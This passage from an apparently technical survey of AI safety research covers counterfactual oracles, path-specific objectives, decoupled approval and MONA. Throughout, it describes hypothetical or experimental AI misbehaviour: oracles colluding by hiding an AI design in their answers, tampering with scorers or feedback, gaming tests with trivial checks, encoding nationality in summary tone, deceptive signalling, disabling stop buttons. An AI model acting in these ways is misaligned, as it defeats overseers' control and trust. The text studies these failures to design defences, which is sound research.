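Suppose, with the same scores as before, that each oracle has a 1% chance of erasure, readers always build the AI if they see the design, and the AI rewards only oracles whose answers contained the design. When an oracle's answer is erased, its expected reward is about 0.999 (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.8999) if both oracles include the design and 0.9 if neither does. If only one oracle includes the design, its expected reward after erasure is 0.8999, because people build the AI only when they read that oracle's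 answer, and in that case the oracle's reward is fixed at 0.

The outcome therefore depends on how the oracles reason about each other. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, an oracle that expects the other to answer honestly should be honest too. But an oracle might instead use superrationality, which assumes that a similar system will reach the same conclusion. It would then compare 0.999 with 0.9 and include the design. Causal reasoning does not fully remove the danger, because an oracle that expects the other to include the design does better by including it too.

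Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a simpler form of collusion between low-bandwidth oracles, which choose from a short list of safe answers. Two oracles that send 5 bits each have 32 possible answers apiece but 1,024 possible pairs, and a pair of harmless answers may form a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend checking and rewarding the first oracle's answer before running the second. Each oracle must also optimize only for its next answer, or a single oracle could spread a dangerous message over several questions.

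Building only one oracle, or using one erasure event for all of them, may not be enough, because the oracle may not know that the designers have done this. It could propose an AI that searches for other oracles and rewards those that would have made the same proposal. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that another oracle's answer will earn it the maximum reward in this way, the expected gain is about 0.001, ten times what it loses by sending the message. The designers would have to make sure that the oracle was alone and also convince it of this.

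The message might not need to describe an AI. An oracle asked about tomorrow's weather could instead include an argument that persuades people to reward every oracle that gives the same argument. An oracle that knows less about the world has more reason to suspect that other oracles exist, so this problem could appear early in the development of oracles.

A related failure can occur without any reward. Suppose two predictors each simulate the world without itself, one to forecast share prices and the other to forecast crop yields. Both forecasts could encode the design of the same AI. In the first predictor's simulation, people build the AI from the crop forecast, and it manipulates share prices so that they encode its design. The same happens in the second predictor's simulation, with the roles of crop yields and share prices swapped. Both forecasts are correct in the simulated worlds, but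 a pair of harmless forecasts would be correct too, and the example doesn't show which pair the predictors would find.

One proposed solution is for each predictor to suppose that its own algorithm outputs nothing wherever it runs, including inside similar predictors. Two such predictors would then both describe a world without either forecast. But it is hard to define which computations are similar enough, just as a world in which every attempt to calculate the millionth digit of pi gives 7 is easy to imagine but hard to specify.

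### The scorer as a target

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument holds only if the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scorer. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner considers this a large assumption. The scorer is a physical machine, and an oracle that can manipulate people might also be able to alter the machine or its records. People couldn't check the answer for signs of this, because under this design they aren't allowed to read it. Turner argues that making the scorer harder to hack has the same weakness as putting a dangerous AI in a stronger box, since people are still running a system that looks for ways around their defences.

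Dai replied that a simple scorer would at least be much safer than ordinary feedback. The computer could store the answer in memory with almost no processing, obtain the correct value independently, and calculate the distance between the two. No person or complicated program would interpret the answer, so a cleverly written message would have little to exploit. This mainly protects the comparison, and a scorer that must look up a share price in three months' time also needs a trustworthy source for the price.

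Paul Christiano argued that the problem is one of inner alignment, which concerns whether a trained system pursues the goal its designers trained it for. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a system's parameters to reduce its error, and Christiano did not expect it to favour tampering. But the system might acquire a goal of its own that gives it a reason to tamper.

Dai then compared a system that minimises the real distance between its answer and the correct value with one that minimises the number the scorer calculates. The two behave identically in every training episode without tampering, so the designers can't tell them apart by observing their behaviour. Even the first system might tamper with the world. If the correct value is a company's profit, it could change the profit to match its answer. The designers need a system that treats the correct value as something it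 can't influence, even if it has found a way to influence it. Dai thought such an agent rather unnatural, and the problem harder than it had first seemed.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit on training by feedback. In one example, engineers train a system to say whether code is correct, using an engineer's judgements as labels. If the engineer makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable system will report what the engineer would say instead of what it believes. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would misjudge harder code, training may still produce a system that does this. This second result applies to any training method that does not favour some equally capable systems over others.

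The same problem would affect a scorer that relies on a faulty source. If the scorer reads wind speeds from a jammed instrument that always shows 0, the oracle gets its best score by forecasting 0, whatever the actual wind speed. Choosing the training episodes at random doesn't help if the scorer makes the same mistake in all of them.

### Learning from rare erasures

When there is no erasure, the oracle can either receive a reward of 0 or skip the update. Both rules leave it with the same best answer, but they can affect learning differently. Suppose the reward is minus the squared error, and the system has no data on which episodes had an erasure. It tries answer A 50 times without an erasure, for an average reward of 0. It tries the better answer B 50 times with one erasure and a squared error of 4, for an average of −0.08. It now ranks A above B, although it has no evidence about A's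 accuracy. With a 1% chance of erasure per attempt, 50 attempts pass without one about 61% of the time. Skipping updates when there is no erasure avoids these misleading zeros.

Dai proposed skipping these updates, and the critic who had raised the problem agreed that this would fix it. Learning would still be slow, because an oracle with 1% of its answers scored needs about a million questions to get 10,000 scored answers, and people read almost all of its early guesses. One of these guesses might persuade someone to release it, but only by luck. If the oracle chose 100 bits at random, the chance of producing a particular message would be less than one in 10³⁰. The risk would be greater if dangerous messages were common among the kinds of answers that training favours.

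Dai suggested training the oracle on existing data first, so that it doesn't start from random guesses, and using erasures to keep it up to date. The variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* has erasures only in the oracle's planning model, so people never lose a real answer. But the model must then learn from other evidence to predict correctly what happens when nobody reads the answer.

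### Whether the oracle cares only about the current question

Shutting the oracle down after each answer doesn't guarantee that its goals are limited to the current question. If its objective includes how well later copies of itself perform, it may use its answer to make their questions easier. An oracle whose objective covers only the current question, and which considers only what its answer causes, has no reason to do this.

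Training can favour longer-term goals even if it scores each episode separately. A commenter gave the example of an algorithm that keeps a system unchanged after a success and replaces it with a random one after a failure. Suppose an ordinary system succeeds 90% of the time, while another manipulates the world so that it succeeds 99.9% of the time. The ordinary system lasts 10 episodes on average, and the manipulative one lasts 1,000. Even if only one in a hundred random systems is manipulative, such systems will be in use about half the time.

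Christiano did not regard this as an episodic algorithm in the usual sense, because it effectively optimises total performance. He said there are arguments that most commonly used algorithms optimise performance within each episode, at least approximately. He knew of no mechanical test for this, and suggested asking instead whether an algorithm makes systems with a particular property more likely to survive.

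Dai expected gradient descent to do better than the commenter's algorithm, because each update reduces the error in the current episode and so moves away from parameters that sacrifice current accuracy for future gains. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger was less confident, because systems that care about the future may be simpler or easier for training to find, even if nothing explicitly rewards them. The boundary between episodes is also artificial in the real world, and a system that has learned to plan ahead within an episode may keep planning beyond it. Dai replied that an oracle that gives a single answer has no later steps to plan for, but concluded that designers probably need a general solution to inner alignment instead of a separate fix for each way it can fail.

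Selection can also happen outside the training algorithm. *Joint Scoring Rules* suggests that competition between companies, or training methods that keep the best of a population of models, could favour predictors that influence outcomes. A model trained only on historical data might also start influencing outcomes once it is in use and has learned that it can.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment with 201 people that shows how such selection could begin. An AI repeatedly predicted participants' choices using a fixed policy. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants adapted their behaviour. Anyone who chooses predictors by recent accuracy might therefore select the ones that people conform to, even if nobody trained the predictors to have that effect.

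### A predictor with no stake in outcomes

Bengio and colleagues try to avoid these incentives by training the predictor in their Scientist AI design only on a fixed dataset. The predictor is intended to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and the data. Most text enters the dataset as a record that someone made a claim, and the predictor must separately estimate whether the claim is true. This is meant to stop it from simply imitating people, including their goals.

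The predictor is called disinterested because no part of its training may depend on the effects of its answers. Developers cannot base rewards on those effects or choose between saved versions of the model by how accurate they were after release. They may, however, add observed effects to the dataset for a later training run. The predictor still learns to forecast what an answer would cause, treating the answer as an intervention, but training never favours it for causing one outcome over another.

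A formal version of this condition, consequence-invariance, considers ways of swapping possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. If σ is such a swap, a consequence-invariant predictor Q satisfies

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every query about y given x. Suppose a counter moves left or right, partly in response to the predictor's forecasts, and swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged. A predictor that pushes the counter towards +5 from one side must push it equally towards −5 in the mirrored position, so it can't steer the counter to +5 from everywhere. It could still steer it to 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry of the training process only, because a partly trained predictor will usually break it by making uneven mistakes.

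They then prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates to withhold answers that would make a specified harm noticeably more likely. A predictor is dangerous if, even with this guardrail, releasing its answers raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit. At any step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

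The safety case depends mainly on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. For example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration and do not assume independence. If 1% of predictors instead shared a blind spot for gradual manipulation that caused all 10,000 mistakes, R would be at least 1%.

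The argument for a small C is that nothing in training points towards dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Testers might show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small. The wider safety case also assumes that the ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, and it does not cover deliberate misuse or harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

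The design avoids the problem of rare feedback because the predictor learns from the whole dataset without waiting for erasures. There is also no reward for a later AI to supply, since the data are fixed before anyone releases an answer. The predictor might still infer that a malicious agent is at work in the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that an honest predictor would then predict harm from that agent, which would make the guardrail more cautious. They would count a hidden goal that training produced inside the predictor among the rare dangerous cases that the bound covers. Turner's and Hubinger's concerns therefore become questions about C and R. The bound applies to a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave interactions between several predictors for future work.

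Friedl and colleagues say that their impossibility result also applies to Scientist AI, citing an earlier paper on the design. The result concerns training methods that have no preference among equally capable systems. In a newer paper, Bengio and colleagues, who include Friedl's co-author Francis Rhys Ward, expect their method to have such a preference, because a single fact can explain what many people say about it. A predictor that represents the fact can therefore describe the data more compactly than one that models each person's claims separately. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption to test, and accept that they have only partly solved the problem of getting a system to report what it knows.

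### Answers for people who will read them

Most research on performative prediction, where a prediction affects what it predicts, does not assume that the answer goes unread. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding models that work well in the conditions their own use creates. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that finding predictions that remain calibrated after people react is often as easy as ordinary supervised learning, but warns that such predictions are not always desirable. In the startup founder's case, a forecast of 0.1 is correct, but announcing it helps make failure likely.

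In Scientist AI, separate code called the scaffold decides which answer to release. It looks for a probability q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

so that the predictor would still give the same probability after taking the answer's effects into account. If several values qualify, the scaffold chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. Someone still has to choose the rules, but the choice is no longer hidden inside a trained network.

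Heitzig suggests his set-valued answers as a rule for this step, though he notes that the scaffold releases a single answer. Designers would also have to choose between two versions of the rule. One gives the founder an interval from 0.1 to 0.4, which omits the optimistic values 0.8 and 0.9 because repeated announcements that start from no answer never reach them. The other includes every self-confirming value and gives 0.1 to 0.9, which is fairer to the possible outcomes but much less informative. Heitzig leaves open which version is better.

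Another option is to ask what would happen under each possible reaction to the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a Covid forecast. If the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%, policymakers introduce social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise, they do nothing and there are many. No single forecast can be right, but a forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it, and both predictions remain correct after people read them.

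Conditional forecasts create a different incentive to influence people. *Joint Scoring Rules* points out that a predictor can affect which action people choose by misreporting what some of the actions would lead to. If it exaggerates the dangers of an action whose results are hard to predict, people may choose a more predictable one, and then nobody finds out that the forecast was wrong.

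## Path-specific objectives

A stop button and the people who read an oracle's answers are both channels through which an agent can affect its own score. Taylor and Olah's post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* gives a rule for ignoring any such channel that someone can define. In one example, an agent maximises its reward signal but ignores its influence on the source code of the program that computes the signal. The agent has no incentive to rewrite the program, because it compares actions as if none of them would affect the code.

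As in the ten-step paperclip game, the agent's actual behaviour determines how likely each value of the excluded variable is. The agent can settle on that behaviour only if no alternative would score higher under those probabilities.

### A game with four actions

Taylor and Olah illustrate the rule with an agent that can make paperclips. If nobody presses its shutdown button, its utility is the number of paperclips. If someone does, its utility depends on how well it has shut down.

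| Action | Does someone press the button? | Utility with the button up | Utility with the button down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

No single action passes the test. If the agent is certain to shut down at once, the button stays up, and with the button fixed in that position the agent would do better to make 10 paperclips. If it is certain to make 10 paperclips, people press the button, and with the button fixed down the agent would do better to shut down. The agent never scores more by pressing the button than by shutting down at once, or by destroying the button than by making 10 paperclips.

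If p is the probability of a press, shutting down scores 10p and making 10 paperclips scores 10(1 − p). These scores are equal only when p is ½, so the agent has to choose each action half the time. Both actions then score 5, compared with 2.5 for pressing the button and 4.5 for destroying it.

The agent leaves the button alone, as its designers wanted, but its actual utility is always 0. When it shuts down, the button is up and there are no paperclips. When it makes 10 paperclips, the button is down and paperclips add no utility. It would have got a utility of 9 by destroying the button and 5 by pressing it. A commenter describes a similar game in which the agent picks 0 or 1, an opponent sees the choice and copies it, and the agent scores 1 only if the two numbers differ. Under the rule, the agent picks at random and expects to score 0.5, although it always scores 0.

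Armstrong's *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes a fixed reference distribution, which cuts the arrow from the action to the button in a causal graph. If we also set the button by intervention, the four-action game no longer needs a mixture. The agent makes 10 paperclips if a press is less likely than not under the fixed distribution, and shuts down if a press is more likely than not. But if the fixed distribution puts all its probability on shutting down, the agent wrongly expects no press, makes 10 paperclips and earns 0.

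Path-specific objectives also take the baseline from a separate default instead of the agent's own behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues cite Taylor's post but not Armstrong's note, so the resemblance to the note is only in form.

### Delicate state

Taylor and Olah do not specify which channels an agent should ignore. Farquhar and colleagues propose that it should ignore its influence on delicate state, meaning any part of the world that is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (easy to harm by deliberate influence).

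They give five reasons why a state might be subtle:

- There may be no ethical ranking of its values, or it may be wrong to write one down, as with people's political views.
- A ranking may exist, but the designers may not be able to describe it well.
- The reward may be unenforceable. If the state is the machinery that computes the reward, an altered version might no longer punish the agent for altering it.
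- The law may forbid deliberate influence, as it can with the market price of an asset.
- The designers may want to separate roles, much as a judge may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

Removing the incentive to influence a delicate state makes an agent safe only if the state is stable, which means that behaviour not aimed at influencing it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily for someone who knows where to press but stays shut if people fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. They also compare it to a website that makes users type a command by hand before deleting their work. Requiring the command prevents accidental deletion but does not stop an intruder, whereas a password would help against both.

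They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already think critically while others try to influence them from many directions. But nobody knows how to prove that a state is stable, although a single example of harm can show that it is unstable. Anything that can be manipulated will be harmed by some behaviours, so stability is a matter of degree and depends on which behaviours are likely.

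A state can be unstable because the actions that earn reward also do harm. Suppose a reader would click on a moderate article with probability 0.3 and on an inflammatory one with probability 0.4, and that the inflammatory article makes the reader's views more extreme. A recommender with no incentive to change those views still chooses the inflammatory article, because the reader is more likely to click on it now. Farquhar and colleagues raise a case of this kind and relate it to *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021), which argues that an agent can systematically influence a variable without having an incentive to.

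### The objective and the proof

Farquhar and colleagues consider an agent that acts over many time steps. At each step, they divide the state of the world into a delicate part Z and a robust part S, which covers everything else. The agent's action can affect both parts at the next step, the two parts can affect each other, and the reward can depend on the action and both parts.

They then remove the arrows that run into Z from the agent's actions and from S, at the current step and every later one. Removing only the arrows from the actions would still let an action change Z by changing S. The arrows from Z to S and to the reward remain, so the delicate state still affects the outcome.

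The path-specific objective is the effect of an action a, compared with a default action a₀, along the paths that are left. Let π be the policy the agent expects to follow at later steps, and let Z(a₀) be the whole sequence of delicate states that would have followed the default action. The objective is then

E[U_π(a, Z(a₀))] − E[U_π(a₀)]

The second term is the same for every action, so the agent maximises the first. When there is only one step, the objective is the natural direct effect.

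The proof that this removes the incentive to influence Z has four steps:

1. Fixing π for the later steps leaves only one decision, so Everitt and colleagues' path test applies.
2. With the arrows into Z removed, no directed path leads from that decision to any future delicate state. By the path test, the reduced graph allows no incentive to influence Z.
3. By Pearl's definition, the effect along the chosen paths equals the total effect in a modified model, where every equation that used Z receives Z(a₀) instead.
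4. An agent that maximises the path-specific objective in the real world is therefore maximising ordinary utility in the modified model. Its incentives are those of the reduced graph, which contains none over Z.

Side effects on Z remain possible, as Farquhar and colleagues note.

For the robot with the stop button, M is the delicate state and leaving the button alone is the default action. The objective therefore uses a stop probability of 0.4 for all three actions, and the values match those under causal indifference with q = 0.6: 6 for leaving the button alone, 5 for disconnecting it and 7.2 for saving its work. The robot saves its work and leaves the button connected.

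### Three ways to choose a baseline

The designers need a value for the delicate state that would have occurred under the default. Farquhar and colleagues propose three ways to get one, and each can give the robot a different chance of being stopped. In the middle row of the table, the designers assume a chance of 0.2.

| Baseline | Source of the delicate state | Leave alone | Disconnect | Save work |
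|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy | A simulation of a trusted policy | 6 | 5 | 7.2 |
| Assumed drift | A rule for how the state usually changes | 8 | 7 | 7.6 |
| Fixed state | The current state, which is "still running" | 10 | 9 | 8 |

None of the baselines gives the robot a reason to disable the button, but the robot saves its work only under the first. With a fixed state, it plans as if it will keep running and doesn't prepare for a stop.

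Farquhar and colleagues consider the default policy the most principled choice, but it requires a simulation good enough to show how the whole system would have developed under that policy. Assumed drift requires only knowing how the delicate state tends to change. A fixed state requires only a record of the current value, but it is a poor approximation if the state would soon have changed anyway.

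The baseline must not depend on anything the agent's current action affects, or the incentive returns. It should also not depend on the policy the agent is learning, because the standard proofs that learning converges would no longer apply. If the designers use the delicate state that the agent's policy actually produces, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning, including the incentive.

### What experiments cannot reveal

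Farquhar and colleagues explain that a designer without a trustworthy simulation generally cannot estimate the objective from experiments when effects extend beyond one time step. This follows from a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl about variables that lie on both an included path and an excluded one.

Suppose a recommender shows an article today, which may affect the reader's mood tomorrow. Mood is part of the robust state, but it affects the reader's tastes, which are delicate. A good mood leads to a taste for comedy and a bad mood to a taste for drama. The reader then clicks if their taste suits their mood. To score a new article, the objective combines the mood that article produces with the taste that the default article would have produced through its effect on mood. The calculation therefore uses two values for the same reader's mood.

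Now suppose that half of readers will be in a good mood tomorrow, and that this share is the same for either article. If neither article affects anyone's mood, mood and taste always match in the calculation, and the new article scores 1. If the new article instead gives every reader the opposite mood from the one they would have had with the other article, mood and taste never match, and the new article scores 0. Every possible experiment gives the same results in both cases, because each reader can see only one of the articles first.

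Farquhar and colleagues point out that the effect can still be identified under further assumptions. Designers can make these assumptions in a simulation, because they know the equations and can run both versions of events with the same random numbers. Weaker assumptions may give upper and lower bounds on the effect. The three baselines are approximations that don't require identifying the effect. They remove the incentive even when their estimates of the delicate state are wrong, though a bad estimate can still lead the agent to choose a bad action.

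The designers also need a causal graph, but it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables. They have to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is hard if it is a person's beliefs. They also have to decide which states count as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

### Barging past a person

The first experiment is a small task in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent gets a reward of 1 for taking a long path and 10 for taking a short one. A person, whose position is the delicate state, blocks the short path. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward but opens the short path.

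An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a return of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective and a fixed-state baseline evaluates each plan as if the person stayed on the short path. Under that assumption, barging does not clear the way, so the agent takes the long path, for a return of 1. Farquhar and colleagues also calculated a corrected return that subtracts 11 for barging, which gives the ordinary agent −1 and leaves the path-specific agent at 1.

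In this task, the designers could have penalised barging. The experiment shows what happens when they leave the penalty out, as they would have to if they couldn't describe the harm.

In a second version, the agent has a 10% chance of taking a random action at each step, so it sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. After a push, the fixed-state baseline for the agent's next decision is "in the river", and the agent takes the short path. Its average return is 1.43, and its corrected return is 0.9. The difference of 0.53 suggests that it pushes the person about once in 20 runs.

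Farquhar and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage. After an accident, the corrected return is −1 if the agent takes the short path and −10 if it takes the long one. The agent responds to the state it finds, without having planned to bring it about. But the objective also gives it no reason to help the person out of the river.

### Recommendations and changing tastes

The other experiment uses a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which studies systems that make their task easier by changing the people or data they deal with. For example, a recommender can make its users' tastes more predictable.

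Krueger and colleagues found that a learner may not exploit such an opportunity until someone adds another layer of training. In one test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past choices. Cooperating lowers its immediate reward by 0.5 and raises its reward at the next step by 1. A learner trained only on immediate reward should never cooperate, and the basic learners almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. Learners in large populations often cooperated, because selection favoured those that had improved their own future conditions.

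Their remedy is context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level without population-based training, except that with only ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in the recommendation simulation.

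Farquhar and colleagues ran that simulation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The probability that a user clicks on an article depends on their taste for it, and each click earns the recommender a reward of 1. Users who click become more loyal, meaning they visit more often, and users become more interested in whatever the recommender shows them. The researchers treated tastes as delicate and loyalty as robust, reasoning that a service may fairly win loyal users by serving them well.

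Each recommender was a small neural network that learned from clicks by gradient descent. Population-based training copied the best recommenders every 10 steps, over 2,000 steps. To apply the path-specific objective, the researchers selected which recommenders to copy by scoring them on baseline tastes rather than users' real tastes, which the recommenders might have shifted. The fixed-state baseline used users' original tastes, and the default policy recommended articles at random. Under assumed drift, each user's preference for their favourite kind of article grew slightly at every step.

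Across 100 random seeds, all three baselines slowed the drift in tastes compared with no intervention, and the default policy did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

But tastes still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users in this simulation always become more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender also shows people the same topics more often, which speeds up the drift even without an incentive to do so. Tastes are not stable here, so removing the incentive does not protect them. Farquhar and colleagues could not say how much drift was too much because they had no account of which tastes were desirable.

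At first, context swapping produced less drift than the path-specific objective, but only because changing environments slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and tastes drifted further. Farquhar and colleagues give two reasons it is an imperfect baseline. Each learner eventually returns to the environments it has influenced, so the incentive weakens but doesn't disappear. The copies also diverge, so they stop being good estimates of what would have happened in the learner's current environment.

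The objective doesn't control these side effects, partly by design. In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues contrast the objective with impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing people's preferences relative to a baseline. An agent with such a penalty has an incentive to stop people from developing new interests, while one with a path-specific objective has no incentive to change or preserve their interests. However, path-specific objectives don't prevent echo chambers. Adding an impact measure might help with those but would bring back some of the unwanted incentives.

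### Earlier methods in the same form

Farquhar and colleagues argue that their framework generalises several earlier proposals, each of which can be read as a choice of delicate state and baseline.

| Earlier method | Delicate state | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | The feedback mechanism | The agent's own policy, sampled separately |
| Counterfactual reward functions and uninfluenceable learning | The reward function or the process of learning it | A default policy |
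| Clicks predicted from original preferences | The user's preferences | A fixed state |
| Optimising the current reward function | The reward function | A fixed state |
| Context swapping | Whatever the learner's earlier actions changed | A limited pool of other environments |
| Olah and Taylor's rule | The variable on the ignored channel | The agent's own policy |

Utility indifference and counterfactual oracles are not on their list, and the paper doesn't cite the main works on either. But there are indirect links. Taylor and Olah remarked that their rule seemed similar to utility indifference. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) name counterfactual oracles as a similar design, because an oracle never learns from an answer that a person has read.

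Decoupled approval is for agents that could tamper with their own feedback. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor how much they approve of the other. It then learns only from that answer.

Suppose an agent can work or tamper. The supervisor's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. An ordinary learner asks about the action it takes, so it receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, and it learns to tamper. A decoupled agent asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes. If it tampers 20% of the time, the average bonus is 2 whichever action it asks about. Its average scores are then 3 for working and 2 for tampering, which preserves the true difference of 1, so it learns to work.

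Uesato and colleagues prove this for any tampering that shifts all scores equally. Let δ(s, k) be the true approval of action k in state s, and c the shift caused by the action the agent actually took. In the version based on policy gradients, which adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected approval, the average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] E[∇log π(k | s)]

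The last term splits into a product because the agent draws the two actions independently. The product's second factor is always 0, so the tampering has no effect on the average update. The proof does not cover an agent that could make the supervisor approve of tampering in particular, since that would raise one action's score more than the other's.

The method was tested in a three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The simulation stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw.

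| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval rows are for the policy-gradient versions. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Most of the improvement over ordinary learning came from using approval. An agent maximises approval one step at a time, so it has no reason to create opportunities to tamper later, but agents trained without decoupling still took the opportunities they came across. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector missed in many episodes.

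The baseline in decoupled approval changes as the agent learns, so the standard convergence results that Farquhar and colleagues wanted to keep do not automatically apply. Uesato and colleagues prove convergence separately for their version of Q-learning.

### Later training work

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) trained agents with path-specific objectives in two small games. In one, a signaller who is strong 90% of the time chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees the choice decides whether to attack. The signaller gains 2 if the opponent doesn't attack, and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. It does best by always defending, since the opponent then never attacks. This earns 2.9 on average, compared with 2.8 for honest signalling, but deceives the opponent whenever the signaller is weak.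 When the researchers cut the path from the signaller's choice to the opponent's decision during training, the signaller learned to be honest.

In the other game, the signaller sees a number and the other player bets on it. The signaller's utility depends entirely on the bet, so after the same path was cut, every policy scored the same and training could not favour the useful one, which is to report the number truthfully. The path-specific objective removes helpful influence along with harmful influence, because both use the same path. An alternative method, which checks each new policy for deception and rejects those that fail, found the best honest policy in both games.

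*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies incentive analysis to language models trained by reinforcement learning. It cites the 2022 paper and describes decoupled approval as a similar approach with stronger assumptions. In its method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", the agent maximises only its reward for the current step, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. This removes every path from an action through later states to later rewards, whereas the 2022 objective removes only the paths through a chosen variable. The method needs no default action, because the overseer's forecast replaces the actual later rewards. The researchers prove that the agent has an incentive to influence the current state and reward but no later ones.

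In one experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, so that poor code passed. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on separate, more thorough ones. In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then made decisions from the summaries. Nationality perfectly predicted the right answer in the data. Ordinary training, unlike MONA, led the model to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

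The protection depends on where the approval comes from. When the researchers based approval of a summary on the decision that a frozen copy of the model then made, the summaries encoded nationality again. Basing approval on this outcome restored a path from the summary through the later decision to the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces and extends part of this work, describes the choice of approval method as an open problem, since the guarantees may weaken towards those of ordinary reinforcement learning as approval relies more on outcomes.

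MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step, and it doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that returns the expected test answers. It may also prevent the agent from learning good plans that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to expert Go players at the time.

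*Resist and Update* (2026) uses a similar construction inside a language model, with no documented influence from path-specific objectives. The method finds internal variables that affect the model's answer, stated confidence and caveats, then holds them close to the values they would have in a counterfactual case with no incentive to misreport. In three model families, this made answers resist illegitimate pressure while still responding to evidence. This counterfactual baseline keeps outside pressure from influencing the model's reports, whereas a path-specific objective removes the model's reason to influence something outside itself.

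## The earlier designs written as direct effects

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier methods have the form of a path-specific objective. The stop-button designs and the counterfactual oracle also have this form, under conditions that differ between designs.

An ordinary agent values an action a at E[U(a, M(a))], where M(a) is the value the mediator takes because of that action. Each of the designs puts a baseline B in its place:

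V(a) = E[U(a, B)]

B can be a constant or a random variable, but it stays the same whatever the agent does. Subtracting the score of a default action a₀ gives

V(a) − V(a₀) = E[U(a, B)] − E[U(a₀, B)]

Only the action differs between the two terms, so the difference is a direct effect of a. An agent that maximises V also maximises this effect, since V(a₀) is the same for every action. The agent has no incentive to influence the mediator, because B would have the same value under any other action.

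If B is one fixed value m, the difference is the controlled direct effect CDE(m). If B is M(a₀), the difference is the natural direct effect. If B is random and independent of everything else, the difference is the average of CDE(m) over the distribution of B.

### The stop-button designs

Let U(a, 0) be the agent's normal utility when nobody presses the button, and U(a, 1) its utility for shutting down after a press.

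Under utility indifference, the compensation makes the agent's expected utility equal to E[U_N | M = 0; a]. If the action is the only common cause of the button press and utility, conditioning on the button not being pressed is equivalent to intervening to keep it unpressed, so this expectation equals E[U(a, 0)]. Subtracting the same expectation for the default action gives the controlled direct effect, CDE(0), so the baseline is the constant "no press".

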